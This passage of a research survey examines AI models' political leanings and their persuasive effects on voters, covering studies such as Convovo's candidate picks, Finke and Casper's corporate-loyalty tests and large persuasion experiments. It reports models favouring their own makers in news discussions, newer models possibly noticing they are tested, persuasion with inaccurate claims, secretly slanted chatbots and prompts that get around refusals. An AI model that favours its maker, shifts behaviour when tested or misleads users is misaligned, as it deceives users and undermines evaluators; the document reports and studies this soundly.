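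The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, and the models' choices mostly rose with the steps. But their preferences were least coherent on personal freedom and religion, which are among the subjects that divide voters most. The models passed only about 40% of the time on these subjects and did much better on the preservation of life and species.

A model's preferences may be inconsistent because it switches between several rankings. Suppose it judges housing policies A, B and C by cost in a third of its answers, by fairness in another third and by freedom in the rest. If these standards rank the policies ABC, BCA and CAB respectively, the model will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, even though every answer follows a sensible standard. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports inconsistencies that one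 noisy ranking cannot explain, and they remained when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. If this explanation is right, it may be a mistake to ask for a model's one true ranking, because its preferences depend on which standard the question brings up.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences affect anything else a model does. They first replicated the coherent choices in seven models, using scores that predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as a particular policy, that the model had earlier ranked either high or low. A panel of other models, which did not know the outcome at stake, preferred the work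 done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the model to do well, the panel preferred that work 76.8% of the time, which shows that it could detect extra effort.

Shen, Clark and Mitra's study had already made it doubtful that what a model picks on a test shows what it would try to bring about, and Zhou and Ackerman's result weakens that inference further. The preferences may still be real, just as a good translator can have political opinions and work equally hard for clients of every party.

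### Ratings by people of both parties

Voters mostly read models' ordinary answers, not their test scores, so it makes sense to measure how people perceive those answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models 30 political questions on subjects such as gun control, school vouchers and tariffs, and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. The raters compared answers, judged whether each was biased, and gave the direction of any bias. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and even the Democrats among them noticed the slant.

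The size of the slant varied widely between models. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17, where negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats. Raters saw it as leaning left on 27 topics and neutral on three. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, with 21 neutral topics, six that leaned left and three that leaned right. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers used more ambivalent language and raters found them less slanted. Part of the slant therefore seems to come from how models present their answers, which an instruction can change.

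These rankings also go out of date quickly. Fox Business reported in 2025 that OpenAI's models were the most slanted and xAI's came second. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that raters judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. The two accounts probably differ because they cover different sets of models.

An accurate answer may seem biased to people who are wrong about the facts, such as supporters of one party who are mistaken about whether crime has risen. Raters may also overlook what an answer leaves out, such as the best argument against a tariff, if they have never heard it. All the raters were Americans, and an answer that seems left-wing to them might seem moderate in Germany.

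Another approach is to classify the arguments in an answer instead of asking how it feels to read. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test that did this for six chatbots. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, so training on the internet doesn't make one-sided answers inevitable. However, this method can't detect an answer that presents both sides but makes one sound much more convincing.

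### Reactions to what users plan to do

People often tell a chatbot what they plan to do without asking about its political views. A researcher can invent two such users who are alike except that one plans to volunteer for a gun-control group and the other for a gun-rights group. If the model calls the first plan admirable but urges the second user to think about the victims of shootings, it favours one side without stating an opinion. This method is useful for models that decline direct political questions, since they may still encourage some plans more warmly than others.

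Its main weakness is flattery, which Adam Johnson noticed in ChatGPT. A model that praises every plan will look neutral here, even if it slants its summaries of ballot measures. The plans also must match closely. If one user intends to block a road and the other to write to a senator, the model may be reacting to the risk of arrest rather than the cause.

### The Convovo study

In October 2026, researchers at Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, published a forced-choice test on real candidates. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, they asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor in that year's midterm elections. The prompt added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's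 GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of the races.

Convovo reached the models through their APIs, which developers use to build models into their own products. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. OpenAI objected that the study therefore did not reflect people's experience of using ChatGPT, and that the prompt explicitly required a recommendation. Parikh said that simple prompts could get around the refusals, and that the recommendations then largely matched those in his study.

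OpenAI is right that the figure doesn't mean ChatGPT tells 97% of its users to vote for Democrats. Its objection is weaker if the aim is to find out whether the model has a leaning at all, because forcing a choice is meant to bring out preferences that a model would not volunteer. But the percentage is a poor measure of how strong the preference is. In Mazeika and colleagues' equation, a tiny difference between two scores produces a 97% to 3% choice if the spreads are also tiny. A model that slightly preferred the Democrat in every race would get the same result as one that thought every Republican would be a disaster.

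The candidates still made some difference. Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment. The models also searched the web for different things before answering. GPT more often looked up healthcare and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT searched more often for the Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents, whereas Grok was more likely to search for both.

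Their sources also differed. Grok cited Musk's social network X in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. It also cited nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three, so a business agreement could conceivably affect which candidate a model recommends.

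At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh reran 30 of the races with web search turned off to separate the models' own preferences from the influence of their sources. He gave the models the candidates' names. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok made no choice in 27 and picked the Democrat in three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was "in the weights", the internal numbers set during training, and that Grok's came from its search terms and sources.

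This is the most useful result in the study because it shows that two equally lopsided records can have different causes. OpenAI would probably have to retrain GPT or instruct it differently to remove the leaning. Grok's developer might be able to change Grok's recommendations by changing which sources it uses. A leaning that comes from sources can also change without the company intending it, for instance if a voter guide shuts down.

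Thirty races are a small sample, though, and GPT may have recognised most of the names while Grok did not. Grok's refusals could then reflect a lack of information rather than a lack of preference. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* also reports that every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text), possibly hidden instructions, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If this text was also present when search was off, it did not produce Republican choices by itself, but it may have included instructions on how to search. Grok's developer did not comment before the article's deadline.

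A better test would give each model the search results the other found. If GPT still picked Democrats after reading Grok's sources, the preference would be its own. Researchers could also invent two candidates with identical careers and swap their parties to test whether the model was responding to the party label or to something else about the candidates.

Japan's election of February 2026 provides more evidence that sources matter. Miyazaki and Hall had five models choose from eleven parties when advising imaginary voters who differed in gender, region and policy views, which produced 36,300 observations. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* reports that all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views because of the sources the models could access. A reader who saw only the recommendations might have mistaken them for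 evidence of a communist bias in the models. A follow-up with four of the most powerful models available in March 2026 found the same pattern.

The sources a model reads may also explain why Grok's results differ so much between tests. In the Washington Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones, while in Convovo's test Grok 4.7 overwhelmingly preferred Republicans. The tests used different versions of Grok, and one asked about issues while the other asked about candidates. But it is also quite possible for a model to absorb mildly left-wing views in training and then recommend Republicans because it has just read a conservative voter guide.

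### Loyalty to the companies that make them

Models can also favour a side for reasons unrelated to left and right. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models from those companies discuss them. The 25 kinds of prompt included asking whether an article was correct and how it reflected on the company. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was.

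Some companies attract worse stories than others, and some models are more favourable to every company, so Finke and Casper adjusted the raw scores for both. They then measured how much more favourable a model was to its own company than expected. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means that a model is completely favourable to its own company and completely unfavourable to all the others. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04, all far too large to be chance. Finke and Casper found no good evidence of favouritism in the models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

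One story reported that Grok had looked up Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. Asked how a user should change their behaviour towards xAI in response, Grok 4.3 answered "No changes needed" and praised the company's openness. DeepSeek V4 Pro read an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and said this was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more. Such answers matter politically because voters and legislators are deciding how to regulate these same companies. Either answer might be defensible on its own, so a user could not spot the favouritism without comparing how the model treats other companies.

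Finke and Casper suggest three explanations, which could all be partly true. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation. It may have done so by accident, for example by training them on its employees' writing. Or a model may have independently developed the aim of protecting its maker. The first two can overlap. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on political subjects but also to be careful not to harm Anthropic's reputation through its own actions. An accident seems the simplest explanation, because it requires neither a dishonest company nor a scheming model, but the experiment was not designed to distinguish between the three.

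At each of the four companies, the newest models showed the least favouritism. This may be real progress, but newer models may also be better at noticing tests. At least 23 answers from two of the Claude models expressed some suspicion of being tested. One raised the possibility that the user was checking whether the model would believe fabricated documents about Anthropic.

### What would show a stable opinion

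To count as favouring rent control, a model should at least take the same side across many wordings of the question, as some models did in Ceron and colleagues' tests. It should also give the same verdict in French and German. On the Swiss proposals, GPT-5.4 mostly did so, while Mistral's model often did not.

A stable opinion should also hold across tasks. If a model agrees with rent control on a questionnaire, it should tend to present it favourably in an essay and recommend it to a city council that has stated no view. The evidence for this is mixed. Models lean left in their questionnaire answers and word choice, and people of both parties read their answers as left-leaning, which would be a strange coincidence if the models had no leaning. But the leaning weakened on real Swiss proposals, and models did not work harder for outcomes they had preferred on tests.

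A stable opinion should also not depend much on who is asking or what the model has just read. Current models do worse here. They often shift towards a user's stated ideology, and Grok's choice of candidates seems to have depended almost entirely on its searches. A model may have good reason to change its answer when it reads new evidence, but not when a question uses the word "view" instead of "thoughts".

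By these standards, several leading models have fairly stable leanings on many domestic issues, usually to the left, but they have nothing like a detailed, settled political programme. GPT comes closest in the Convovo study, since it mostly chose Democrats with or without search. However, that result comes from one forced prompt and does not show whether GPT would favour the same candidates in a long conversation with an undecided voter.

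Stability over time is harder still to establish, because companies keep replacing their models. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that chatbots were sensitive to steering and that the traits they associated with particular candidates shifted over time. Even an accurate audit from early summer may therefore be out of date by a November election.

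## How far AI models change people's political views

The political leanings of AI models would matter little to politics if their answers didn't change people's views. Researchers test whether they do by measuring people's opinions before and after a conversation with a model.

In many of these experiments, researchers tell the model to argue for one side, which is called instructed persuasion. These experiments show how a campaign or government could use a model to change people's views. They don't show the effect of the model's own opinions, because the model argues for whichever side it is given. To measure that effect, researchers have to study unprompted slant, a tilt in a model's ordinary answers that nobody asked for in that conversation. Most of the evidence and nearly all of the large effects come from instructed persuasion. In a few well-known experiments that fall between the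 two, researchers secretly gave a model a slant and then let people use it normally.

### Models told to persuade

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles talk with a model about their country's coming election. The model argued for one of the leading candidates over three to five rounds of conversation. Another experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

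*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, a conversation of about six minutes with a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Across all four settings, the changes were well above those that researchers usually find for political advertising, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Models could move people towards either side (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026), so the persuasion did not depend on the model's own leaning.

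A shift of 3.9 points is movement on a scale where 100 is full support for Harris, not the share of Trump voters who switched to her. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump, and only people near the middle are likely to change sides. Lin and colleagues also found changes in how people said they would vote, but participants said this minutes after the conversation and may not have voted that way. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put some of them on guard. A user who asks for a neutral summary has no such warning.

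Models can persuade people without a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people. Written messages from language models changed attitudes even on policies that divide the American parties, such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study of the subject. In it, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 models that argued for an assigned side, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues and were balanced between left and right. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

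Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 percentage points. The methods companies used after the initial training made a bigger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were apparently the same size.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A political group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any AI company's permission.

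Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a model's arguments to each person's details, as many people worry AI will do to voters, added less than half a point on average. They tried this in three ways, including training on participants' age, gender, ideology and party. They also randomly assigned the models to eight styles of argument. Giving people a lot of facts and evidence worked best, shifting views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only "Be as persuasive as you can". Some techniques that psychologists recommend, including appeals to the listener's own moral values, did worse than this plain instruction.

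Conversation also worked better than a single message. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word text, and the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for either interaction or tailoring. The two studies more or less agree about tailoring. On interaction, the *Science* study is more convincing because its samples were much larger, and a small experiment can easily miss a difference of three points.

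The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

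The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. Models may make false claims because they have to keep producing new claims and run out of accurate ones. If so, a company could not make its chatbot harmless just by removing the errors, since a chatbot with the same number of true claims might persuade people just as well.

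A chatbot's accuracy may also depend on which side it argues for. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that chatbots' facts were less reliable when they supported right-wing positions. Nature Asia reports that they also said this happened even when the models were explicitly instructed to be truthful. So if a left-wing and a right-wing campaign gave the same chatbot the same instructions, voters would hear more falsehoods from the right-wing campaign.

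### Models against expert persuaders

These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how well a person would do in the same position. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with several groups of people across 18,978 text conversations. The participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI. In the main experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy questions for about 14 minutes.

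Ordinary people recruited online moved their partners' views by 4.7 points, and the AI models did 8.2 points better. The researchers then ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. This group moved views by 7.2 points. The researchers also tested 56 competitive debaters, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours each on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved views by 8.3 points, which was still 4.6 points less than the models. Professional canvassers, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, moved views by 6.9 points.

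Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could see how the researchers had instructed the AI, how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and what the AI would have written at any point. They were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI.

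The coached debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half, while the models had replied almost at once with 294 words. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models no longer outperformed them.

Attitudes on a questionnaire are easy to change, so the researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and Claude by about 21 pence. A pound is a small sum, and few people have strong feelings against Save the Children, so this result is weak evidence about whether an AI could get a lifelong Republican to vote for a Democrat.

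All the models in these experiments were instructed to argue for a position. The experiments show that a good model can argue very effectively for a company or campaign in text conversations. If Claude or Grok argued this hard for its own opinions whenever a user mentioned politics, those opinions would matter a great deal, but ordinary answers are usually much less one-sided.

### Slants that researchers added in secret

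In *Biased LLMs can influence political decision-making*, Fisher and colleagues made ChatGPT partisan by adding a hidden instruction to every message. One such instruction was "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat", according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*. The 299 participants were almost evenly divided between Republicans and Democrats. They gave their opinion on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage, then asked the chatbot about the subject and gave their opinion again. Those who had talked with a biased version tended to move towards its side.

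Fisher and colleagues chose obscure subjects because few people have firm views on them. That probably made the effect larger than it would be for abortion or gun control. But voters are most likely to need a chatbot's help with subjects they know little about, such as the dozens of local contests on Mia Taylor's ballot. The bigger limitation is that the experiment's chatbots were told to answer like radicals. No major company does this, so the experiment shows the danger of a secretly partisan chatbot rather than the effect of the chatbots people use.

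A chatbot with a milder slant can also influence people's political decisions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Wise, Zhou and colleagues asked 336 people whether to change American defence spending. Some discussed it with a neutral chatbot, others with one that framed the question in terms of particular values. The framing changed people's budgets even though the researchers controlled the content and used neither false information nor open partisanship. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025) reports that Fisher's biased chatbots also often tried to persuade people by reframing topics.

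People can also pick up an opinion from a tool they are using only to write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a public issue, such as the death penalty, standardised testing in schools or voting rights for people with criminal convictions, while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set the suggestions to favour one side.

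In a survey afterwards, the participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Most people thought the suggestions were reasonable and noticed neither the slant nor the change in their own views. The researchers warned some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither prevented the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

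AI can influence people in this way even if they never ask it about politics. A person using an assistant to write to her senator about the death penalty may think she is only saving time. But the researchers gave the assistant in the experiment a consistent slant, while an ordinary assistant may suggest an argument for one side in one sentence and for the other side in the next.

### What ordinary answers do

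There is much less research on models that nobody told to take a side. An early study, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), found that American voters moved towards the Democratic candidate after talking with models that had no instruction to persuade them. The models it tested are now several generations old.

More recently, researchers at Yale tested questions that hardly seem political. They had people read the summaries that popular chatbots produce in answer to simple questions about historical events. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that the summaries influenced readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had intended them to. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) adds that this happened even when the information was accurate. The need to leave most things out of a summary may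 help explain this. An accurate account of a strike can start with the workers' wages or with the businesses that had to close.

Ordinary answers change people's views, but that isn't necessarily bad, since people may have learned something true. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose to judge the change by comparing it with how views change in a deliberative poll. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree, and then survey them again. Most people could accept this as a fair way to change someone's mind, even if they disagree about which policy is best.

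Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The subjects included taxes, benefits, climate policy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans talk with GPT-5, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Llama or DeepSeek. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked about travel.

On average, conversation with a model moved opinions in much the same pattern as the deliberative polls had, tending to raise support for proposals where deliberation had raised it. The pattern held for questions about both American politics and AI, but not among people who talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The effects were smaller than in experiments where researchers tell a model to persuade.

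This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a slant. The comparison mainly shows whether proposals that gained more support in the polls also gained more from the chatbots. Suppose deliberation changed support for three climate policies by 0, 1 and 2 points, while a chatbot changed it by 1, 2 and 3. The patterns would match perfectly, even though the chatbot raised support for every policy by a point more than deliberation did. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that a model might move people in the same direction as deliberation by quite different means, so they do not want companies to train their models to match the polls.

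Deliberation in the polls had brought Republicans and Democrats closer together, but talking with a model did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this may be because chatbots are more likely than someone from the other party to tell users what they want to hear, though they did not test this explanation. If they are right, chatbots can inform people about a policy without exposing them to disagreement.

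The six models had very similar effects. That matters because, as the school loan example showed, rival chatbots cancel out one another's influence only if they lean in different directions. But each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences between them.

The standard also has limits. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and nobody can do that with perfect neutrality. All the participants were American. Some of the polls were several years old, and Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much. A model with newer or better information might be right to move people in the opposite direction from an old poll.

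In the missing experiment, researchers would write a balanced version of a model's ordinary answer to a political question and show the two versions to different groups of people. The difference between the groups' views afterward would be the effect of the slant. Testing only the ordinary answer doesn't separate the effect of its slant from the effect of the useful things people learned from it.

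### Why people change their minds

The best-supported explanation for the models' persuasiveness is that they make many factual claims. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and that the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between conditions. In the 2026 study, they slowed the models down, which cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the models lost their advantage over human experts. Participants also rated the slower models much lower on the strength of their arguments and on how much participants had learned from them.

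But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made about five claims per conversation, judging by the increase the researchers report, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down models, which made 12. People may be better at choosing the argument that will affect a particular listener, or each additional claim may add less than the one before. Slowing a model down also changes other things, including the length of its messages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims.

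If claims account for much of a model's persuasive effect, they could also explain how an unprompted slant works. Suppose an answer about rent control contains six claims against it and four in favour. If each claim moves the reader by 0.3 points and opposing claims cancel, the two extra claims against rent control would move her by 0.6 points, far less than 37 claims for one side would. This estimate is rough because Hackenburg and colleagues measured one-sided conversations. It also assumes that the reader gets both sides. David Rand, a senior author on the Nature and Science papers, told AIhub that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

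It is debatable whether all this counts as persuasion in the sense of offering reasons that a person can assess. A listener could check any one claim, but 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation is more than two a minute, which is too fast for anyone to check. People in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as closely linked as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. A model that makes many claims quickly therefore exploits a weakness in its listener's judgement to some extent, even if nobody designed it to.

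The evidence is weaker for another common explanation, that chatbots persuade people because they are polite and do not get angry or call their opponents stupid. People rated Claude as more empathetic and enjoyable than the canvassers, but they also rated it higher on everything else, perhaps because it had convinced them. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, users enjoyed some models much more than others, but the models had similar effects on their opinions. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by making a model ruder while keeping its arguments the same.

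People are less persuaded by an AI they think is politically biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to talk each of them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party.

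Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. People who read that warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back. But most of the effect remained, even though they had just read that the chatbot was biased against their own party.

This warning probably worked where the warnings about the writing assistant did not partly because it told people which side the AI was on. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a more general notice that AI systems can be biased had a significantly smaller effect, which is a problem for companies that rely on small print saying their chatbot can make mistakes. People in a conversation also have someone to argue with, whereas someone who finishes her own sentence with a suggested phrase may not feel that anyone is trying to convince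 her. Accusations of bias also do harm when the chatbot is right, because DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made people hold on to mistaken beliefs.

The last explanation is that people adopt the AI's words as their own. Psychologists have long known that writing in favour of a position can make a person believe it, and Digital Watch reports that the researchers who ran the writing experiments explain their results this way. To test part of this idea, they gave other participants a list of arguments to read, which had a smaller effect than the suggestions. However, Particle.news reports that attitudes moved even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If so, seeing a suggestion while deciding what they think may be enough to influence people.

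### Whether the effects would hold outside an experiment

Nearly all the participants were volunteers who did online surveys for money. People who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger or a chatbot may react differently. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI did better than people in 45 of 49 subgroups, which is some evidence that the results apply more widely, but every subgroup consisted of people who had chosen to take part.

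The participants also paid more attention than most voters would, since few people spend 14 minutes on a single policy in their free time. But they chose to spend that long. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues paid people the same fixed fee if they stopped after two exchanges, and on average they continued for seven. The difference in attention matters most for campaigns that want to send persuasive chatbots to voters, because most voters would ignore the messages. It matters less for unprompted slant, because someone who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure wants to read the answer.

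People in experiments may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. That could inflate the change measured a few minutes after a conversation, but it is a poor explanation for a change that remains months later.

Some of the change lasts, but much less than at first. In the Science study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the longest follow-up, part of the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect any extra giving by those who had talked with the AI. So a conversation in January would probably have little effect on a vote in November,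 though one in the week before the election might have a good deal more.

However, people who use a chatbot for political questions are likely to use it again. Suppose someone has one slanted conversation a month, each conversation moves her by 1 point, and 40% of her total shift survives until the next. Her shift just after a conversation would level off at about 1.7 points. It would be larger if the part that survives the first month fades more slowly after that, as the follow-up after five to ten months suggests. It would be smaller if arguments she has already heard no longer affect her. Nobody has tested which of these happens, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research.

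The experiments usually compare people who discuss a political issue with a model to people who discuss something else. Outside an experiment, a voter who doesn't ask a chatbot about rent control may hear about it from a campaign leaflet, a friend or a social media post, which can also be slanted. If the chatbot's answer is more accurate than the leaflet it replaces, the voter may be better off with it even though it leans to one side. Voters in real campaigns also usually hear from the other side, while most participants in these experiments heard only one advocate.

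## Whether the influence reaches election results

A slanted chatbot can change who wins an election only if enough voters use it, its answers move more of them toward one side than the other, and the change lasts until they vote. The 2026 US midterms were the first since chatbots became popular, and several research groups recorded what voters asked and what the chatbots answered.

### How many voters asked

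Estimates of how many Americans used AI for the election run from 8% to 40%. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, and 8% said they were using chatbots to find information related to the elections (*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). The 40% figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonprofit, and researchers at the Carter Center. It counts anyone who had used AI for at least one election task, according to Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*.

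The broader question explains part of the gap. Someone who once asked ChatGPT when the polls close might not count that as using a chatbot for election information, and so might say no to Pew but yes to a question about that particular task. But a gap remains even when the two surveys cover much the same activity. In the Carter Center survey, 25% had used a chatbot to learn about candidates for Congress or governor. In Pew's, 76% of the 8% wanted to know where the candidates stood on the issues, which is about 6% of adults.

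Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. The Carter Center's figure rose from 14% to 25% in two weeks, so Pew may have asked before many people began their research. But even 14% is more than twice Pew's figure, so the two surveys probably also reached different kinds of people, or their respondents had different ideas of what counted.

Other estimates fall in between. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters said in May that they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The lower figures are probably the better guide to persuasion, since a person who only asks where to vote gives a chatbot little chance to change her mind. But Pew's figure may miss people who read an AI summary above their search results without thinking of it as a chatbot. In the Caucus AI survey, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to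 learn about candidates.

Most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes how the political scientist Jonathan Nagler examined collections of real queries to Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and far more of these asked for facts, such as the date of the election, than asked whom to vote for. In Pew's survey, 40% of those who used chatbots for the election, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

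The voters who would be easiest to persuade also seem less likely to use a chatbot. Only 9% of those undecided about Congress told Caucus AI that they were likely to use one, compared with 15% of those supporting Democrats and 17% of those supporting Republicans.

### What the chatbots answered

In October, researchers at Yale had about 2,500 people look for election information with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini in their usual way. The participants lived in 35 states with Senate races and already used a chatbot at least weekly. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, 36% of them asked for help choosing a candidate. When they asked without describing their own views, only Grok recommended anyone with some regularity, in 14% of conversations. When users described their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

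Like the advice Claude gave Mia Taylor, these recommendations may simply apply the user's own views. A chatbot's leaning could still affect which of the user's priorities it puts first or which facts it mentions. The Yale researchers also point out that a chatbot's follow-up questions affect what users reveal about themselves, and so what it recommends. They did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or favoured one party.

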